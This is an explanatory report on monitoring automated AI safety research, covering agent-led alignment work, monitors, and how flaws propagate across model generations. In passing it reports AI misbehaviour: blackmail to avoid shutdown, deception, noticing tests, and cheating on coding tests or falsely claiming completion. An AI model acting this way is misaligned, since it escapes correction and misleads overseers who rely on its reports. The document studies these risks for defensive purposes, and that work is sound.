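# Monitoring automated AI safety research whose results shape future models

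## How AI systems came to do safety research

Automated safety research is AI safety research in which AI agents do a substantial part of the work. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. It can write and run code, open files, start experiments and report on them. Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when they cannot easily check its work. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. Agents now write training data, propose training methods, run tests on new models and read the results.

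A research output is anything that automated safety research produces for later use, whether a finding, a dataset, a training method, a metric, an evaluation, a monitor, or a written set of principles for a model. The successor model is the next model, which developers train, select or judge using those outputs. A flaw in an output can carry over into both the successor and the tests that should reveal the flaw, which is the main reason to expect mistakes in this research to do more harm than mistakes in other AI work.

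### How a model is made

Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in four broad stages: pretraining, post-training, evaluation and release. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The network picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it only continues text. In post-training, developers train it to behave as an assistant. They give it worked examples of good answers to copy (supervised learning), then have it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score (reinforcement learning). The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict how human raters would judge an answer.

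During evaluation, the company tests the model for skill and for bad behaviour. It then uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. In practice the stages overlap, because developers test intermediate versions, called snapshots, and return to post-training when they dislike the results.

Safety researchers contribute at every stage of a model's development. They help choose the pretraining text, supply data and scoring methods for post-training, design evaluations and advise on release. Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives several examples in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which the company mitigated before release. Staff also worked to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent acts harmfully,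 for example by using blackmail to avoid being shut down. They made new supervised data, new reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate fell to roughly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, by Leike's account, has stayed there. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, staff found a dataset that made the model much more likely to notice when it was being tested, and removed it. The finished model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. These are a developer's reports on its own models, but they illustrate how directly safety research can affect a released model, since adding or removing a dataset can change how the next model behaves.

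Researchers cannot measure safety directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for the property they care about, such as a score on an honesty test in place of honesty in use. The most familiar kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce the results of existing research when given the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and fifteen months later had little room left to improve on the benchmark. The ability to reproduce results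 is a proxy for the ability to do original research, since a researcher who cannot reproduce a result is unlikely to produce a sound new one, but the two abilities are not the same.

Automated auditing is the proxy for alignment that Anthropic relies on most. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web. The agent tries to get the target model, the one being tested, to misbehave, and a separate judge model scores the transcript. All three are language models. Leike considers this the best alignment metric available, but also a very imperfect one.

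A monitor is a person or AI system that reviews the research process or its outputs for errors and rule-breaking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An online monitor examines every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. An offline monitor reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a human. Anthropic says the monitors are meant to catch immediate threats and behaviour that builds up gradually across agents, which is a different task from catching mistaken analyses.

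### The plan to automate alignment research

In March 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable enough, and just aligned enough, to speed up the research that more capable systems would require. The system would not have to surpass the best human experts. People would need to recognise its good proposals rather than solve the whole problem themselves, and he thought that judging an idea was often easier than having it. Automation would also let a company turn computing power into research, which was useful because OpenAI had more ideas for alignment work than people to pursue them.

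OpenAI soon adopted the idea. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) said the company's goal was to build a sufficiently aligned system that could help solve all other alignment problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Leike that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team had four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, when the team was announced. OpenAI would run this researcher at great scale and "iteratively align superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than humans. According to *AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, the first automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a still more capable one, and so on.

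The plan therefore depends on the first automated researcher being trustworthy. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the aim as a *trustworthy* human-level researcher, and most of OpenAI's programme focused on establishing that trust. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

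Leike later moved to Anthropic and kept the plan. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that developers have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but that they do not have to align a superintelligence directly. This asks for more than the 2022 proposal, whose safeguard was that people could tell a good idea from a bad one. Leike thinks the step is manageable because a human-level researcher would work in the developers' own field, where they can read and understand what it does. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they consider an important part of the work. OpenAI has also kept the aim. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company now hopes to have a model that can advance "deep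 learning and alignment" by March 2028, some months after the original four years run out.

Developers want AI to do safety research mainly because they fear that human safety research will fall behind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on the plan, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work and that there may be very little time for it. Human researchers work slowly, and there are few of them. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith says the problem might turn out to be easy enough to solve with a little human labour, but he does not want to rely on that. Speed matters more once AI also does capability research, which makes models more able, because the systems that need aligning then arrive faster.

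One objection to automating alignment research is that an AI that is good at it will probably also be good at capability research, because much of the daily work is identical. In a 2022 passage that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes and criticises, Leike conceded that a system close in design to his proposed product might accelerate AI progress more than alignment. He argued that machine-learning research would be undergoing automation by then anyway, so an alignment version would hardly change the overall pace. Capability research is now being automated, as he predicted. That strengthens the case for automating safety work as well, though it is unclear whether automated safety work can keep up.

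### From Agent N to Agent N+1

Bowkis and colleagues set the plan out as a loop. They number the generations of agents and call the current one Agent N. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on methods for aligning Agent N+1, which is more capable. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, the combined judgement, from all the evidence, of how likely the successor model is to be unsafe. In their version this is an estimate of a probability:

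P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimated risk has to be low, and the estimate has to be calibrated, so that among many models given a 99% chance of being free of the fault, about 99 in 100 are. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2.

The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. People must first establish by other means that the initial agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps provide the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 about Agent 2, and so on up to a system of any power. The hope is that if each increase in capability is small, the previous agent can do the extra research it requires. Bowkis and colleagues add a condition for cases where Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research. The assessment must then estimate not only whether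 Agent N+1 will behave well, but also whether its research can be checked well enough to support a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2.

The division of labour between people and AI agents shifts with each generation of models. Early on, agents improve methods against a given metric, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs, while people choose the targets and put the assessment together. The agents still make many small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a particular transcript. Later, agents invent the metrics and research programmes and increasingly write the assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to their readers. People would then mainly review the results, as a funding body does with its grants.

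Bowkis and colleagues focus on research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors, so that developers trust a model they should not. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and cases in which researchers know they have found no solution.

### What AI systems already do

Present practice looks like the early stage. By January 2026, on Leike's account, Claude had taken over a good deal of the alignment work at Anthropic:

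- It writes almost all the research code, most of which people still wrote by hand at the start of 2025.
- It carries out standard workflows mostly on its own, such as collecting a model's answers, running evaluations and supervised training.
- It does the automated auditing that finds and quantifies misalignment.
- It does most of the transcript reading, which means going through records of what models did.

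Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses to test candidates' research ideas. People still supply most of the research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, but Leike estimates that this takes a very small fraction of the team's time. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. In 2026, researchers also tried agents on more open-ended alignment problems, giving them a numerical score to optimize.

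In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its August work at AL4, up from under 1% in February. It put more than 90% at the level of collaboration or above and found no work at full autonomy.

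The method calls for some caution because the models being measured did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and sorted them into 542 groups of varying specificity. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor such numbers.

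The 26% also covers all AI research and development, with no separate figure for safety. Anthropic's figures for one week of July 2026 show that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven work. If the second total is part of the first, the AI-driven share of computing power was about twice as high for safety research as for other research. One week is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort.

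In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published an outside assessment of the wider trend after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. However, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. One person's faster work need not speed up a whole laboratory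 as much, but the gap between this figure and the 1.9-fold increase is a reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of progress. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Five days later, Anthropic went further in a company filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article he wrote with a bot. In the filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI assistance doubles the pace of capability improvement. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

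Human checking has not sped up to match. By June 2026 Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of that code had become the bottleneck. At the end of November Anthropic introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which describes the rule, objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt. The exemption also means that safety research can be the first research to use a new frontier model, when its developers have the least experience of how it goes wrong.

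## Why a mistake in this research can cost more than other mistakes

Anthropic's exemption makes sense if safety research is the use of a new model that can least afford a delay. There is also a case for treating it as the use that needs the most care, because mistakes in it may have a higher expected cost than mistakes in any other AI work. The argument has five steps:

1. AI agents do a growing share of safety research, and developers use some of the outputs to make the next model. An agent might propose a new way of selecting pretraining text, for example, or write the principles that the next model learns to follow.
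2. The next model then does safety research itself, including some of the checking.
3. An error in an output can therefore pass into the successor model, and from there into the successor's own research and its checks on later models.
4. People may fail to catch the error, because much of this research has no clear success criteria. An agent may even invent a metric and then optimise against it, in an area where few people are expert.
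5. Errors in most other AI work have no such route into later models, so they do less damage.

If all five hold, the outputs that shape future models need monitoring of their own, beyond what developers apply to AI work in general.

Parts of this argument already describe current practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 devise further training for an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the snapshot came close to the released Opus 4.8 on measures of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This was an experiment, and the ten failures do not cover all of alignment, but it shows that few steps separate an agent's proposal from a near-production model. Claude models also audit new Claude models, so part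 of the checking already depends on earlier generations.

The later steps are less certain. Experimenters have measured flaws passing from one model to another in some settings, but this does not show that flaws grow over several generations of released models. Anthropic treats growth as one of several possibilities. It writes that if models come to build their own successors, today's rare misalignment "could compound", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also thinks such models might discover alignment methods that people have missed or, failing that, be wise enough to halt development.

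### Expected cost

The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by the loss it causes. Splitting the probability in two makes the role of checking visible:

expected cost = p × m × L

Here p is the chance that a piece of work contains a material error, meaning one large enough to change a decision, m is the chance that the checks miss such an error, and L is the loss if it passes. The figures below are invented, and the unit of loss is the loss from one ordinary product bug.

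| Error | p | m | L | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in an ordinary product | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Flawed safety evaluation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| Dangerous mistake by an agent with live access to critical systems | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 |

On these figures, the expected loss from the flawed evaluation is 250 times that from the product bug, although the flawed evaluation is half as likely to occur. Weaker checks multiply the expected loss by five, and the greater severity of the mistake multiplies it by 100.

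However, an agent that can change settings in a power grid or a hospital network has twice the expected cost of the flawed evaluation, because its L is ten times as large. The order would reverse if L for the evaluation were more than 200 units. The claim that mistakes in safety research have the *highest* expected cost therefore needs an argument about the size of L, and the fact that a mistake can pass from one model to the next is not enough. The weaker claim, that their expected cost is far higher than that of ordinary bugs, is much less sensitive to the figures, because L for the evaluation would have to fall from 100 to 0.4 before the two were equal.

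These expected losses are also per piece of work, so a company that ships 1,000 product changes for every safety evaluation would expect to lose 20 units to bugs and 5 to mistakes in the evaluation.

L averages very different outcomes. Many flawed evaluations would do no harm, because the model happens to be safe or another test reveals the problem. An L of 100 might mean a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units, and nobody has a good way to estimate either number.

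The chance that checks will miss a mistake is also hard to estimate. For ordinary bugs, a company can study past incidents. Anthropic did this for claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents. A flaw in a safety evaluation may cause no visible incident for a long time, so developers have no comparable record of how often their checks fail.

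L also grows as models become more capable, since a mistaken judgement about a weak chatbot can do only limited damage. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a personal overview of the field, says that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. If L rises tenfold, developers have to make p × m ten times smaller to keep the expected damage the same.

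### How a flaw can survive several generations

If the checks on each new model have a 50% chance of catching a particular flaw, and developers remove the flaw once they catch it, the flaw has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of surviving four generations.

Suppose the flaw also damages the checks. It might have entered through data that developers use to train both the successor and its monitor. If the chance of catching it halves with each generation, from 50% to 25% and so on, the flaw survives four generations with probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375, or about 31%. The table also shows a more hopeful case, where each model improves the checks and the chance of *missing* the flaw halves instead.

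| Generations | Checks stay the same | Flaw weakens the checks | Checks improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 13% |
| 4 | 6% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% | almost 0 |

When the flaw weakens the checks, its chance of surviving levels off at about 29% over many generations. The effect adds up when a new flaw enters with every generation. If the checks stay the same, about one flaw remains on average, no matter how long the process runs. If each flaw weakens the checks on itself, about six remain after twenty generations, and the number keeps rising.

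Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, expects an outcome closer to the hopeful case. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models have a "basin of alignment", a region of good behaviour into which training pulls them fairly easily, so that an aligned model can help supervise and align the next. Part of his evidence is an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who rewarded a model for passing a lie detector that read its internal activity. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working under heavy optimisation against it even though they never updated it, but this is a result from only one setting. Garriga-Alonso says he is not fully convinced of his own thesis, and he considers the limited abilities of present models the biggest objection to it.

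Which case applies depends largely on whether a flaw can affect the checks. A test that people wrote before the flawed work began, and have not revised in light of it, should keep catching flaws at the same rate. But developers who select models by an unchanging test also select for whatever it wrongly rewards.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, illustrates this with a simple simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has both a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. In the simplest version, where score and value follow a bivariate normal distribution centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

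1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative about value (ρ = 0) and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. Selecting by an uninformative test raised the share from 25% to about 35%. In more elaborate versions, deception fell significantly only when evaluators improved, the tests changed over time, and new beliefs could enter the population. Eicher chose the distributions, and a neural network does not hold a list of separate beliefs. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate how strong it is in real development.

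### Which outputs carry the highest stakes

Because expected cost depends so heavily on L, a reviewer needs some idea of which outputs can do the most damage. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a useful division:

- Empirical alignment research covers designing and running experiments towards a goal that somebody has already set, such as finding out which training methods raise a benchmark score.
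- Conceptual alignment research covers working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work covers making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

Researchers usually design metrics alongside their experiments, but Cotton-Barratt classes metric design as conceptual work when considering automation. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He adds that subtle misalignment in the AIs doing the research could cause different amounts of damage in the three areas, but he does not rank them.

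Ordinary errors differ in how far they spread. An error in an experiment usually affects one result, and another team can repeat the experiment. An error in work done directly on a model affects that model at once. Conceptual errors can spread furthest, because they change what other researchers try to achieve. Bowkis and colleagues point out that once agents propose their own metrics, a flaw in a metric will pass into all later research that optimises against it. The choice of metric mattered for Chen and colleagues' agents, whose methods improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen when several benchmarks defined the target, but not when only one did. Cotton-Barratt raises the possibility that developers might be better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, in which case optimising their best metric could produce a worse model than following their best guess.

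A flawed evaluation or monitor also raises m for everything it checks. In another example with invented figures, ten other outputs each have a 10% chance of a material error, and each missed error causes a loss of 100 units. If the evaluation misses 10% of errors, the total expected loss is 10 units. If a flaw raises the miss rate to 50%, the expected loss rises to 50 units, without any change in the ten outputs.

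The ranking below puts first the outputs whose errors would affect the most later work and take longest to show.

| Rank | Output | What it shapes | When an error would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metric | Every method that agents optimise against it, and the choice between candidate models | Late, perhaps only in use, because scores keep rising |
| 2 | Monitor | Which errors people see in later research | When an independent review finds something the monitor missed |
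| 3 | Model principles | Conduct across many situations, and any training data or tests that developers derive from the principles | Often after release, in situations the authors did not foresee |
| 4 | Training method | The behaviour of every model that developers train with it | During evaluation, if the tests cover the side effect |
| 5 | Dataset | The behaviour of models that learn from it | During evaluation, after which developers can remove the data and retrain |
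| 6 | Finding | What researchers believe and try next | When someone repeats the experiment |

Outputs that rank low can still do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on different mixtures of text about AI. Those given extra text about aligned AI had low rates of misalignment, regardless of when in training it was added. Datasets rank low here because developers can often detect their effects and undo them, as Anthropic did with the data that made Claude Opus 4.5 notice tests.

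An output's intended use can also override its ranking. A finding that a new model is not scheming would move to the top if a release decision depended on it, while a metric for a small exploratory study might belong at the bottom. A reviewer therefore has to know how an output will be used as well as what kind of output it is.

### Whether the problem is special to automated safety research

Alignment is difficult whoever does the research, and people build bad benchmarks too. *automation collapse*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that if researchers validate automated alignment work by empirical testing, people will still have to do safety assurance similar to what human-written methods need.

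A dataset that makes a model dishonest seems to do the same harm whether a person or an agent assembled it. But a person who builds such a dataset does not learn dishonesty from it and may notice the mistake a year later, whereas an agent is replaced by a successor that learned from the dataset and may be worse at noticing the mistake. If people, or models with a different training history, check the work, automated safety research is much closer to ordinary safety research than this argument assumes.

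Capability research also shapes future models, and there is far more of it than safety research. But capability errors tend to come to light sooner, because they usually make the model worse at something developers measure. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that developers can try again after a capability error ruins a training run, but may not get another attempt, or may get one only after serious harm, if an error undermines a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use).

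Carlsmith also finds some comfort in the overlap between the two fields. Capability researchers also have to deal with sycophantic agents and reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve both problems. He thinks this comfort is limited because the solutions may arrive late or depend on more powerful and riskier systems.

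The objection about capability research is still partly right, because some capability work could change a model's behaviour without lowering its performance. For example, a training environment that accidentally rewards cheating might raise a model's coding scores while making it less honest, and developers would then depend on a safety evaluation to detect the change. It makes more sense to base monitoring on how research outputs affect the next model than on which team produced them.

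### Whether repeated trials correct the errors

In the 2010s, many people working on AI expected that alignment would have to succeed on the first attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that this expectation has weakened. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend.

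Leike is similarly hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He expects developers to adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve, and suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Researchers can also practise on model organisms, which are models they deliberately misalign to study the misalignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as a testing ground for this kind of iteration.

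The record so far gives this view some support. Claude took over more and more of Anthropic's alignment work during 2025, while results on the company's measures of alignment improved. If mistakes compounded strongly and unavoidably, those results should have worsened. But people still supervised the work closely, and the most important of those measures was itself an automated audit.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin replies that some alignment claims are unsafe to verify. Researchers generally have to accept more risk to get more direct feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it does not. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person.

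Capability researchers have reasonable options between these extremes. A research idea may be hard to judge, but its quality eventually shows in benchmark scores or profits, and a failure is usually tolerable. Alignment researchers may have no such options. They cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. Rewarding work that looks good to human evaluators is safer, but suspect for other reasons. Griffin claims only that getting feedback on capability research is safe, not that automating it is. He warns that if this difference in feedback persists as AI improves itself, automated alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable in principle.

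Bowkis and colleagues find the same pattern in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until they gave it up in light of experiments and a better theory. Fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, correct errors less reliably. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

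Much of this dispute is about whether serious failures will first appear in small and visible forms. Through repeated trials, developers remove the failures they can see. A falling count may then mean that the model is becoming safer, or that the remaining failures lie outside the tests. Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects many methods to fail once models are far beyond human ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but still treats the problem as unsolved.

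Replication may also miss mistakes. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself because different groups work independently and make different mistakes. Copies of one model share data, training and assumptions, so they are likely to produce correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together. Ten replications by the same model could then all repeat one misjudgement.

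Trial and error is most reliable when mistakes show up where they do little harm. For example, developers can train a model snapshot on a new dataset and measure whether it recognizes more often that it is being tested. But they cannot safely use trial and error to find out whether a much more capable model would still accept correction once it could refuse.

### The cost of checking

Heavy checking takes time that safety researchers may not have, especially once AI speeds up capability research. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for automating now, but distinguishes pipelines, which are processes people have already designed, from research itself, which includes choosing ideas. Its author thinks many pipelines are ready to automate, but is much more sceptical that current AI can take over the research.

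The expected-cost formula gives a rough way to judge whether a review is worth the delay. In the invented example, a review that cut the chance of missing a flawed evaluation from 0.5 to 0.1 would save 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 units, so it would be worth doing if the harm from the delay were smaller than that. Catching every product bug would save only 0.02 units per piece of work. Developers can run slow checks on a few outputs if they accept lighter checks on the rest.

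Carlsmith suggests that agents could keep working while human reviewers evaluate the work and step in when they find a problem. That suits experiments and preliminary findings, since a team can easily discard a bad result later. It works poorly for training data, monitors and evidence for a release, because a new model may have learned from an error, or passed its tests because of it, before a reviewer finds it. People should check those outputs before using them. Anthropic's exemption is therefore reasonable for exploratory safety research with a new frontier model, but harder to defend when the results go straight into the next model.

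## Sorting research tasks by how well they can be checked

Some parts of a research project are easy to check, because a program either reproduces a known result or fails to. Other parts depend on judgement, and on some of those even experts are likely to approve a wrong answer. A reviewer with limited time therefore has to know how easily each piece of work can be checked and how much harm a mistake in it could do.

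### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of working out what a research paper implies. They treat crisp and fuzzy as two ends of a spectrum, with many tasks in between.

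The terms come from Leike's November 2024 post *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. He had described the problem that July in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). His examples of fuzzy questions included which of two chatbot replies is less offensive, and whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. He assumed that such questions have true answers but that researchers usually have only proxies for them. At the time, companies could still pay people to answer most of these questions, but he did not expect that to last.

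A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so people's approval of an answer doesn't show that the answer is correct. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues single out three alignment research tasks as hard to supervise: judging how much a proxy reveals about the property that matters, combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated, and deciding which research directions deserve time and computing power.

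The word "systematically" matters because extra reviewers help with random mistakes but not with a shared tendency to be wrong. Suppose reviewers judge independently and the majority decides. If each has a 30% chance of being wrong, a panel of five is wrong about 16% of the time and a panel of nine about 10%. On a misleading question, where each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the panel of five is wrong about 68% of the time and the panel of nine about 73%. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell whether the question was misleading.

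How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is checking, since a specialist may easily judge work that a non-specialist cannot. Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to become harder over time even for specialists, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments and have more ways to misbehave that need to be tested for.

Models can cheat even on tasks with clear success criteria. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. But when the criteria are clear, a second person can read the code and run a different test, so these failures are usually easier to expose than errors of judgement.

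### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by the questions people ask when they evaluate it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* he distinguishes three kinds:

- In number-go-up research, people mainly ask whether a crisp, quantitative metric improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, whether a result is interesting and whether the mathematics is correct.
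- In conceptual research, experiments and formal proofs settle much less, and people largely have to judge the work by thinking about it.

The two schemes agree at the extremes. Number-go-up work is crisp, while conceptual work is mostly fuzzy and often hard to supervise. Normal science includes both crisp and fuzzy tasks, since experts can settle whether a calculation is correct but may never agree on whether a result is interesting. The crisp and fuzzy labels are more useful for deciding what to check within a project because they describe single tasks, while Carlsmith's categories describe whole areas of research. His scheme also has no separate category for work on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

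Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science. Because people have a good record of evaluating normal science, he is fairly optimistic about evaluating this research when AI does it. Bowkis and colleagues credit that record more to later correction, as happened with the theory of the aether, than to good judgement at the time. This disagreement matters most when researchers infer from an experiment how a much more capable model will behave, because they may have no safe way to test that inference.

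Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual work, and notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to test and improve methods for evaluating the rest.

### Why capability research is crisper on average

Capability researchers mostly target properties they can measure. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

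- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- People or programs can check a solution within seconds.
- They can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality, beyond marking them right or wrong.

A mathematics benchmark with known answers has most of these properties. Judging whether the next model will be honest in use has few of them, because people disagree about borderline cases, such as a tactful omission, and laboratory tests may only loosely predict the model's behavior after release. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because it lacks safe feedback from real outcomes. If Wei's rule of thumb is right, developers will find it easier to train agents for capability research than for the parts of alignment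 research that matter most to a release decision.

This difference holds only on average. Alignment researchers also write plenty of code that either works or does not, and capability researchers also have to guess which ideas deserve a large training run.

### Questions that sort a task

Dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify leaves out a lot. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the tasks in the "hard" group may have little in common. One reader of that post separates out tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of time or money, and expects AI to take those over much sooner than the others. For example, a study with a clear outcome might take a year, but its result need not be a matter of opinion.

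Three questions help a reviewer to place a task:

1. Could two experts who disagree settle their dispute? If they can run the code, repeat the measurement or check the proof, the task is crisp, even if settling it takes a lot of money. If they can only exchange arguments, it is fuzzy.
2. If both experts accepted a wrong answer, would anything reveal the mistake? A later experiment might, or a complaint from a user. If nothing is likely to, or if people have often been wrong about similar questions, the reviewer should treat the task as hard to supervise.
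3. When would the mistake show, and how much harm would it have done by then? A bug that stops a program within a minute does almost none. A mistaken belief that a model is honest might come to light only after the model has been released and millions of people rely on it.

The timing and the harm do not change a task's label, but they affect how serious a wrong label would be. A fuzzy choice about chart layout can usually wait for a later review, but one about which behaviour counts as safe cannot.

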